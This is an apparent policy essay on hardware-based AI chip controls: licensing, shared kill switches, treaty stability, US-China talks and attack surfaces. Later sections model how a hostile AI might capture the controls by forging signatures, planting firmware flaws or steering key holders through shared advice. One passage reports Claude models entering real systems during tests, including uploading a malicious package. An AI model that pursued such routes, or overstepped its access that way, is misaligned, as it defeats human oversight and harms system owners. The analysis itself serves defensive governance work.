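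For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie instead suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states to prevent abuse. Nobody could then disable an owner's chips unless all of those states refused. This protects countries from one another, but not from a usurper who takes over one of them. For example, a president who had seized the country's data centers could sign licences for the chips inside.

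If each licence needed signatures from two of three states and someone seized the chips in one of them, the other two could shut those chips down by refusing to sign. This is an advantage over inspectors, who can only report a seizure. But the two states could also shut down chips controlled by a lawful president. They would have to decide within days whether an emergency order in another country was legitimate, and they might have their own reasons to want that country's chips switched off.

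A refusal also has to take effect quickly, so licences must be short. Dalrymple wants policies that the authorities can update as often as every ten minutes, so that they can respond to an AI catastrophe. But an owner could block the update, so the authorities could reliably stop the chips only if the chips' licences also expired every ten minutes.

Very short licences would make accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose three parties must all sign every week, and each has a 0.1% chance of missing a given week. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 14%, or below 0.02% if any two signatures are enough. If all three had to sign every ten minutes, each could miss only about one signature in a million to keep the yearly risk at 14%. People couldn't review requests that fast, so software would have to sign automatically unless someone intervened, and an attacker could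 target that software.

All-or-nothing signing eases the conflict by removing the option of switching off one rival. States that couldn't single each other out might let a smaller group stop the chips, which would be faster. All-or-nothing signing would be most useful against a misaligned model already running on every major cloud, where separate operators might not all act in time. It would be a poor response to a coup in one country, because shutting down the usurper's chips would also shut down the chips people were using to resist.

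A baseline ruleset makes a wrongful stop less harmful, so key holders can justify acting on weaker evidence. This works well if the danger is a large training run, because ordinary services can continue while the run stops. It works much less well if a usurper or a hostile AI wants an AI workforce. If the baseline allows clusters of up to 16 chips, the owner of 100,000 chips could divide them into 6,250 permitted clusters and keep running copies of a finished model on all of them. If the baseline always allows an approved model, a usurper can use that model too. A stricter baseline would restrict a usurper more, but it would also make a mistaken stop more harmful to everyone else.

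The chips could also require more refusals for a long stop than for a short one. Suppose a weekly licence normally needs signatures from four of five key holders, so any two can stop the chips by refusing. After the chips have been off for a week, three signatures are enough to restart them. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of a wrongful stop is 8.1%, but the chance of one that lasts longer than a week is only 0.86%. The rules would also have to limit how often a minority could stop the chips, or the same two holders could shut them down every other week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has designed a system for sharing the power to disable chips in this much detail.

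## Whether rival states would join a shared system and stay in it

Dividing the keys protects people only if governments agree to share them. A government that joined would give its rivals a say over its chips, and would want something in return. Aarne and Petrie think one major benefit would be reassurance. Once AI speeds up AI research, a state with a small lead might soon have an overwhelming one, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear rival. A state that expected to fall behind might take reckless risks to catch up, or attack while it still could. Chips that proved or enforced limits on the leader's AI could give it less reason to do either.

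### What leaders and laggards want

A balance-of-power guarantee is a promise that no major state will get far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee is narrower. The leader may pull ahead, but it promises that its AI won't threaten other states' independence, above all by making their nuclear weapons useless. Aarne and Petrie describe seven ways to preserve the balance of power:

| Measure | How it would limit a lead | Main weakness |
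|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Chips check the size of models, datasets or training runs | Algorithms keep improving, fastest for whoever has the most AI researchers |
| Cap on total compute | Governments track chips and limit each state's stock | A state with better algorithms gets more from each chip |
| Cap on ability | States agree not to exceed a score on tests | Developers could cheat on the tests |
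| Shared access | The leader lets other states use its best models | Chips can't easily enforce sharing without a trusted third party |
| Mutual veto | Each bloc can disable much of the others' compute | A state could use its veto for blackmail |
| Joint project | All frontier development happens in one international project | Leaders would have to give up their own projects |
| Limit on armed forces | States agree not to build huge drone fleets | Hacking and persuasion need no new weapons |

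Shared access would do the most to weaken a usurper. Other states could run the leading country's model on their own flexHEG chips. They could use it privately but not copy or alter it, and the leading country couldn't take it back. Anyone who then seized power in the leading country would face opponents with equally good AI. But those opponents would all be running the same model as the usurper, so a secret loyalty or other flaw in it could disable all their AI at once.

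A sovereignty guarantee could ban technologies that threaten nuclear deterrence, such as very advanced missile defense. But AI may invent threats nobody has thought of, and ruling those out would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. States could instead promise not to deploy any powerful new offensive weapons, which would also protect countries without nuclear arms. Aarne and Petrie imagine using chips to prove that a military drone's AI had learned to refuse offensive missions. They call this one of their most speculative ideas and note that it isn't clear which strikes on enemy territory would still count as defensive.

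Leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee to a balance of power because they could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. Lagging states have good reason to refuse, since by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, they might be too weak to make the leader keep its promise. They would do better to demand a balance of power while they still had some leverage. A sovereignty guarantee is also poor protection against a human takeover, because someone who seized power in the leading state would inherit its whole advantage and might ignore the promise.

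### A joint project in detail

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes one version of a joint project and includes a draft treaty. The project is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations.

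The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

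Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the kill switches. If any of the nine founders could use them alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 61%. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

America's allies would have some bargaining power, because they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. They could also offer the project money, researchers and a secure supply chain in return for a share of control. That share would give them a real check on any American who tried to seize power. China would gain much less, because it could join only as an ordinary member with a minority stake.

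### When breaking the agreement pays

Critics of AI treaties argue that each side would be too tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and abandons it too, and they race. The model has three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. A value of 2 means that a state considers winning twice as good as keeping the agreement.
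- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or an AI takeover.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation therefore holds if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping to the agreement, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74% chance of winning. If its rival noticed and responded at once, a cheating state's chance would be close to 50%, so the agreement looks fairly safe on these numbers.

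If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is sure to beat its rival. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

When winning is worth 1.5, that point is 33%. (At least one copy of Aarne and Petrie's appendix prints the threshold as 1/U(W), which agrees with the inequality only when winning is worth exactly 2.)

The result is very sensitive to how much a state wants to win:

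| Value of winning | Chance of winning above which cheating pays, 10% risk | Same, 30% risk | Risk above which cheating never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 90% |

If the two sides are evenly matched, the first to cheat has at least a 50% chance of winning. Any figure below 50% in the middle columns therefore means that the agreement fails however quickly the other side notices. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the figure falls below 50% once winning is worth more than about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that is content with what it has. This choice is reasonable, but the optimistic result depends on it.

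Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They round this up because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than a future that may include cooperation. But states act on what their leaders believe, and leaders who put the risk at 2% would cheat if they had a 68% chance of winning.

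### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather have human conquerors than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth *L* instead of 0, the condition for cooperation becomes

(1 − P(doom)) × [U(W) × P(W|D) + *L* × (1 − P(W|D))] < 1

With the original numbers and *L* at 0.5, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 61%, instead of 74%. With *L* at 0.75, it is worthwhile even at 50%. So an agreement is harder to sustain between rivals that would find defeat tolerable. The risk above which cheating is never worthwhile stays the same, because it is calculated for a cheater that is certain to win.

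The 74% threshold also depends on the assumption that the agreement removes the danger completely. If a 5% risk of catastrophe remained while both sides complied, cooperation would be worth only 0.95, and the threshold would fall to 70%.

A bigger problem for defense against takeover is that the model treats each state as a single decision-maker. A president who hoped to rule permanently might value winning far more than the country did. Someone who valued it at 10 and had even odds of winning would gain by cheating unless the risk of catastrophe was above 80%. The agreement is therefore least likely to restrain the leaders who most need restraining, unless other officials can refuse to go along.

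Aarne and Petrie also treat cheating as all or nothing, whereas real governments would argue over refused inspections and unexplained buildings. An agreement might survive a small violation if the offender accepted stricter inspections for a while. But discovering one secret data center would make everyone wonder how many others there were.

### Suspicion and unequal starts

A state may leave a shared system even when cooperation would benefit it, because it expects its rival to leave. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about companies, which may all race because each suspects the others of breaking the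 rules.

The model can be extended to show how much suspicion an agreement could withstand. The extension keeps the original numbers and assumes that a state must decide now whether to cheat and that, if both states cheat at once, each has an even chance of winning. If detection is slow and a lone cheat has a 65% chance of winning, a state does better by cheating once it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that its rival is about to cheat. If fast detection cuts the lone cheat's chance to 55%, that threshold rises to 79%, because cheating is less profitable and being the one who didn't cheat is less dangerous.

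Getting rival states to join is harder than getting them to stay if one side is already ahead. With the original numbers, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08, slightly more than an equal agreement. The laggard would value the race at only 0.27, so it could offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader and still do better than by racing.

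A lagging state that expects to catch up would see less reason to make a deal. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages began to show. Salib (2026) likewise expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The article recommends that the United States be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

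### Verification may be more stable than enforcement

An agreement seems firmer if chips enforce its rules than if they only prove compliance. Before starting forbidden work, a state would have to build new chips without the controls, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone.

They nevertheless think that verification alone would probably be more stable, because enforcement could fail on one side only. If one state secretly found a software flaw that freed all its chips, its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If every key holder had to sign any change to the rules, the cheating state could also refuse to sign a change that would free its rivals' chips. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could drop their own restrictions as soon as they discovered the violation.

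With the original numbers, a state with a 55% chance of winning if its rivals responded immediately would value cheating at 0.74, less than it would value the agreement. If its rivals stayed bound for months and its chance rose to 85%, it would value cheating at 1.15. States might refuse to sign an enforced agreement for fear that they would stay bound while a rival cheated.

How much a flaw in the chips' controls matters depends on the kind of flaw. If a state had to open and alter chips one by one, it could free them from the controls only slowly, and others might notice. A software flaw could let it free very large numbers at once. Nobody has built the full system, so nobody can rule out such a software flaw.

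Verification also has weaknesses. A state could claim to have lost some chips and run them at a secret site, whereas chips that enforced the rules would refuse forbidden work anywhere. A verification agreement could collapse suddenly, leaving both sides with huge stocks of unrestricted chips and a strong temptation to use dangerous methods. The danger of a collapse could make the agreement last longer by deterring cheating. If a collapse raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, a state would need a 95% chance of winning to gain from cheating.

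Enforcement would be the better choice if a few hours of forbidden work could give a state a decisive advantage, because a response would come too late. Aarne and Petrie considered that implausible in April 2025, but that assessment will change as AI systems get faster and more capable.

Rival states are more likely to keep a verification agreement than one with enforced rules, but it may do less to stop a coup inside one of them. A usurper who had taken over a state could stop sending proofs. Other governments would know immediately that something was wrong, but they couldn't stop the chips. Enforced rules would continue to bind the usurper until someone found a way around them.

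### Building chips that rivals can trust

Neither kind of agreement would work if one side suspected that the other had built a backdoor into the chips. Existing commercial security chips are a weak starting point, because companies design them quickly and to resist attackers less capable than governments. Open designs would be better because anyone can inspect them, but they can still contain subtle weaknesses. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of putting some into two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie recommend that rivals design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other. This matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers have no mathematical way to prove that a physical barrier works.

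Two blocs that couldn't cooperate closely could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

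Duplicate processors would be better at preventing secret rule-breaking than at preventing wrongful shutdowns. A bloc could design its processor to give a wrong answer when it received a hidden signal, and the mismatch would lock its rival's chips. Requiring both parties' signatures creates the same problem, because either party can block. Both processors could also share a mistake from the specification, and their outputs would still match.

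Each bloc could also make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend doing the same with the processors, because the bloc that made them could plant a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

A good design also has to survive manufacturing. Under their plan, staff from each bloc would watch the factories, and the finished processors would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing. Customers would receive random devices too, so that an attacker couldn't buy up a compromised batch. Inspectors would examine one device in every thousand in great detail. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be

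1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

If 10,000 devices had been altered, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips. It would do very little against theft, because an attacker may need only one altered device to get a model's weights out of the system, and the chance that the sample would include that device is one in a thousand.

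### American and Chinese willingness in 2026

The United States and China set up a new dialogue on AI in 2026, but they haven't agreed to verify anything. After a summit in Beijing in May, China formally announced an AI dialogue while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular exchanges and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House document quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel was still not working in mid-November, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

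*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures, which make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting what either side can build. These measures could still help, since suspicion is one reason agreements break down.

On November 19, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would also be very hard to verify. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips in drones might one day be used to prove that a person has to approve each attack, but an army could swap those chips for unrestricted ones when a war began.

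Trump's public remarks suggest that he places a high value on winning and considers the risk low, which would make the model's agreement unstable. He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), and he has called the technology "almost completely good". But leaders say such things partly to strengthen their bargaining position, and Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations.

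The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May, Bessent doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. American policy since then is consistent with wanting to keep the lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the November meeting.

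Chinese officials seem increasingly worried about the technology itself. A national standards committee now lists models that deceive their evaluators, escape from tests or improve themselves among the dangers, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. However, the list is nonbinding guidance. Chinese experts quoted in the state-media article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) interpret American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China.

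Both governments would also need to know more about their own companies before they could prove anything to each other. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of just $15 million. China has more rules, but several ministries and agencies share the job of enforcing them.

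Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western scholars, sets out how to check AI commitments through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It also discusses how to do research on verification that both countries could trust. That research could begin without a treaty, and an early start would help because manufacturers would need years to put new controls into most of the world's AI chips.

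## Whether chip controls become a single point of failure

If most of the world's AI chips had the same controls, anyone who captured those controls would gain power over most of the world's AI. Critics therefore think chip-level controls would create a single point of failure, a component whose loss or capture defeats the whole protection. Someone who captured the controls could free their own chips from the rules, stop the chips others relied on, or both.

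### Six components worth capturing

| Component | How capturing it could free forbidden chips | How capturing it could stop permitted chips | Does dividing the signing keys help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | A thief signs licences or looser rules | An attacker destroys the keys | Yes |
| Firmware | A flaw lets chips skip the licence check | A flaw makes chips reject valid licences | No |
| Update channel | Chips receive firmware without the check | Chips receive faulty firmware, or never receive a repair | Only if the key holders must also sign updates |
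| Chip designer | Every chip has a hidden bypass | Every chip has a hidden off-switch | No |
| Factory | Altered circuits ignore the rules | Altered circuits fail on a signal | No |
| Key holders | Enough of them sign for a usurper | Enough of them refuse to sign | Yes, until too many give in |

Dividing the keys among several holders does not protect against a compromised firmware, designer or factory, because a chip with a hidden bypass runs without checking any signatures. Firmware updates are a partial exception. Manufacturers normally sign them with their own key, and a treaty could require the key holders to sign each one too, but few of the holders could properly examine the code they were approving.

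The component most at risk depends on the attacker, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Companies trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware or rearrange their work to escape detection. Well-funded non-state groups could also physically attack chips, but only selected ones. Governments could alter the circuits of individual chips, but the more serious threat from them is a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would have it.

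Attackers with the most resources would probably target the chip designer or the factory, which shared signing keys don't protect. There are very few of either. Nvidia's Blackwell family alone made up half of the world's AI computing capacity by mid-2026, so a hidden flaw in one family of chips could do nearly as much damage as the theft of every signing key. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Taking chips apart could reveal circuits that a factory had altered, but not a flaw in the design, because every chip would match it.

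The risk also depends on how the controls are laid out. FlexHEG puts enforcement in one guarantee processor, which is easier to protect physically but is itself a single point of failure, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The embedded off-switch has thousands of separate blocks, but they may all trust the same signing key. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, is a discouraging precedent for both designs, because researchers have repeatedly found ways around its protections even though Intel is one of the world's most experienced chip designers.

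### Licences in political hands

A government may run the licensing system lawfully, in which case it could abuse the system without stealing anything. If it licensed each chip separately, it could refuse to renew the licences of a newspaper's cloud provider or a hostile university while everyone else's chips kept running. It could give a technical reason and would not have to send police. The chips' owner would have until the current licence expired to get a court hearing, which might be possible with a 90-day licence but not with a daily one.

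The United States may soon debate such a system. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, plans a licensing bill for 2027. In May 2025, according to Reuters, he was planning a bill that would have had regulators write rules for tracking chips and would have stopped chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking, and the 2027 bill would return to blocking unlicensed chips.

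Foster's fairly narrow aim is to prevent smuggling, but a chip without a licence would stop working whatever the reason for the refusal. Foster has yet to introduce the bill, and its effect on the balance of power would depend on who signed the licences, whether chips inside the United States needed them, and whether owners could appeal. If one American agency signed licences for exported chips, the US government could shut down much of the AI in other countries. If domestic chips needed licences as well, a president could also shut down chips belonging to opponents at home.

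Chip controls have already spread beyond security to economic goals. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if 25% of the revenue went to the United States. A draft rule that March would have required foreign buyers of 200,000 or more chips to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*. The revenue and investment terms may help the American economy, but they do little to prevent misuse of AI.

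A government can bargain over an export licence only once, before the sale. If the chips also needed an operating licence, it could bargain again at every renewal, so a buyer with 90-day licences could face new demands four times a year after paying for the chips.

Technical requirements can widen in the same way. Senator Tom Cotton's chip-tracking bill, as introduced in May 2025, would have covered some high-end gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*. It would also have required two government departments to review new security features every year for three years. If the departments decided chips needed more features, the Commerce Department could have required them without another vote in Congress. Such reviews make sense because security technology improves, but they could also turn a location check into a stronger control.

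Congress is trying to limit the executive's discretion over chip exports. American law lets the Commerce Department allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act is mainly meant to stop a president from selling too many chips to China, so it would be much less useful for stopping one who cut off too many people's access to chips.

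### Nvidia and the backdoor dispute

Suspicion alone can undermine chip controls before anyone builds them. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which does not cite any backdoor found by Chinese engineers.

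Nvidia denied the accusation, but within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that the United States was discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025). So the regulator had a real policy to worry about even if Nvidia had built nothing. Nvidia did develop an optional location feature later that year, according to TRT World. Security specialists say that companies can build location checks without weakening a chip's security, but a buyer who can't inspect the firmware has to trust that they have done so.

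Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued publicly in August 2025 against building off-switches into chips. Reber once worked on cybersecurity for the American government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argues that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He says good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and an off-switch would create such a weakness. He also rejects the comparison with phones that owners can erase remotely, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

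Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made people distrust it.

Nvidia's comparison of off-switches to the Clipper chip is only partly fair. The Clipper chip gave officials access to private messages, while an off-switch could stop a chip without revealing any data. Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret control or one with a single key. A public design with several key holders would avoid some of the Clipper chip's problems. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing off-switches, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. But Reber is right that adding an off-switch creates something to steal, and dividing the keys leaves the designer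 and the factory as exposed as before.

Nvidia's promise also depends on its ability to resist its own government. In 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help in getting into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Encouragingly, Apple fought the demand in court, but the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before a judge heard the dispute. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) point out in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that this left open whether the government can force a company to help.

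Nvidia may find it harder to resist government pressure than Apple did, because it needs the government's permission to sell its best products abroad. It opposed tighter export controls for years. Then, in the week that Congress was due to question its chief executive about smuggling, it signalled that it could accept more controls and made its tracking tool compulsory for some customers. The tool can't disable chips, but a foreign buyer would be unwise to assume that Nvidia could refuse forever if Congress or a president demanded an off-switch.

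### The power that governments and companies already have

One reply is that the United States and a few companies already have much of the power that critics fear. Feith (2026), citing the research group Institute for Progress, told a Senate committee that Huawei would probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A buyer that Washington turns away therefore has almost no other source of advanced chips. Many countries also have no chips of their own to protect. Only 30 countries host public cloud centers with GPUs, according to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, so users elsewhere depend on foreign companies that can close their accounts.

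Chip controls should be compared with this existing concentration, not with a world where nobody has such power. An off-switch would add little to the danger for someone who rents from an American cloud company, but much more for a country that owns its chips. If the United States stopped selling chips to that country today, the ones it already had would keep running. With the world's total compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the country's share would fall to 38% of its former level after one year and 15% after two. That would hurt, but the country would have time to negotiate, look for other suppliers and use the chips it had. But if the United States could refuse to renew 90-day operating licences, all of the country's chips could be idle within three months.

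A president can already send police into a domestic data center, but a remote off-switch would work even if the police refused to go.

Many foreign governments would find a remote off-switch for AI chips unacceptable if one country controlled it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for international AI inspections, can't remotely disable a country's reactors. France's AI Commission objected to a much milder measure, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, saying it would strengthen American dominance by slowing foreign development.

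Under a 3-of-5 scheme, in which three of five keyholders must agree to switch off a country's chips, the United States couldn't use this new power on its own, but it could still refuse to sell that country more chips. A country that joined would be better off than it is today only if it got something else in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or a say in how the United States used its own chips.

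### How an AI system might capture the controls

An AI system trying to seize power would have no police and couldn't open a chip without human help, so tamper-resistant enclosures would matter less against it than against a government. But it might be much better than any government at finding software flaws, and it could work on many at once.

An AI system attempting a takeover would most obviously aim to escape the restrictions. It would need chips that kept running after the authorities tried to stop them, or that would do forbidden work. A firmware flaw or a way to forge signatures could be enough. If the chip designer used AI to write firmware or check circuits, the system might be able to plant a flaw itself instead of finding one, much as a secretly loyal model could corrupt its successors.

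A hostile AI could also turn chip controls against the people trying to stop it. Suppose it was running on older chips without controls. If it stole or destroyed the signing keys, or kept new licences from reaching the defenders, the defenders would lose their AI while the hostile AI kept running. The controls would then make a takeover easier, because without them the hostile AI would have to attack each of the defenders' data centers separately.

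The people who hold the keys may be an easier target than the keys. They would have to judge technical evidence quickly, and many would ask an AI system for advice. Suppose the officials in a 3-of-5 scheme all consult the same model, and over some period there is a 5% chance that it recommends signing something harmful. If each official has a 60% chance of following that recommendation, there is a 68% chance that at least three do. If each official also has an independent 10% chance of acting wrongly when the advice is sound, the total chance that at least three act wrongly is 4.2%, compared with 0.86% if they had no shared adviser.

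Adding key holders would barely help. With nine officials and five required signatures, the total would still be 3.8%, because a majority of the larger group is slightly more likely to follow the bad advice. Using different models would help more, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Key holders would also need human experts who could examine the evidence without relying on those models.

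### AI's recent record against security systems

In July 2026 an AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that experts had been examining for two years. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. At half strength, a key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, which a large computer cluster could manage. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

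Licences and rulesets depend on digital signatures, so a similar weakness in their signature scheme could let an attacker forge permission for every chip that used it. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to resist a secret project with around $1 billion, and expected governments to be the ones with secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses. The HAWK attack cost a ten-thousandth of that budget. Much smaller groups, or an AI system working for itself, may now be able to find such weaknesses.

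Anthropic published more results on November 30, this time on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the leading quantum-resistant standards. Three of its four papers, based on an internal Claude model's work, supported the security of some lattice systems. The other described a new attack that would need a quantum computer. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages, but said it expects the attack to improve. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

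That is reassuring for people who can update their software, but less so for chip designers. A chip they begin designing in 2027 could still be running in 2035, and its signature scheme would have to stay secure until then.

AI systems have also broken into computers that nobody meant them to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models tried to conceal their actions in these cases.

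None of this shows that an AI system could capture chip controls. HAWK was not in use, and the lattice attack does not break the current standards. The models in the security tests were trying to complete assigned tasks, not seize power. A careful authority would also keep its signing keys in special hardware with no internet connection, which should be much harder to reach than an ordinary company's network. Nobody has built a full system of chip controls yet, so nobody has been able to test one.

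The results weaken one common reason for trusting a design, that human experts have studied it for years without finding a flaw. AI can also help defenders, as the three favorable lattice papers show, and designers could use it to search for weaknesses before manufacturing anything. But attackers would search later, with better models, when nobody could change the circuits.

### Narrow rules

Sastry and colleagues recommend limits on compute controls. Governments should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy, and use the controls only for dangers that they need to prevent in advance. They should periodically review which technologies still need controls, and give every control legal and procedural safeguards. Bernabei and colleagues would similarly limit what chips report. For example, a chip might reveal that a training run had passed a threshold, but not the data used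 in training.

Legal limits on the use of chip controls protect people only while courts can enforce them, so they are weakest during a coup. Limits built into the hardware are stronger, because a president can't remotely shut down a chip that can only count its operations and report them. A hostile AI couldn't use the controls to shut down defenders' chips either, and simpler controls leave fewer places for flaws. But defenders couldn't use them to stop the AI. Limiting the hardware this way is therefore a better protection against abuse by governments than against an AI that has already escaped control.

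### Varied designs

Petrie would put several kinds of security block in each chip, one of which uses no cryptography. Each block of this kind would store 10,000 secret bits, and the licensing authority would keep a copy. To renew a monthly licence, the authority would have to supply 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the block. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had seen every previous licence would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next one, from roughly 2²⁵ (34 million) possibilities. With a one-second delay after each guess, trying them all would take about a year.

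No mathematical discovery would shorten that search. But anyone who stole the authority's copy of the secret bits could license every block, so this design makes the authority's records more valuable to a thief.

Using several kinds of block on a chip makes it much less likely that an attacker can escape the controls, but more likely that an attacker can wrongly shut the chip down. Suppose a chip has three kinds of block and runs only when all three allow it. If each kind has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker bypass it, the chance that all three can be bypassed is about 0.01%. If each kind also has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker jam it, the chance that at least one can be jammed, which is enough to stop the chip, is about 14%.

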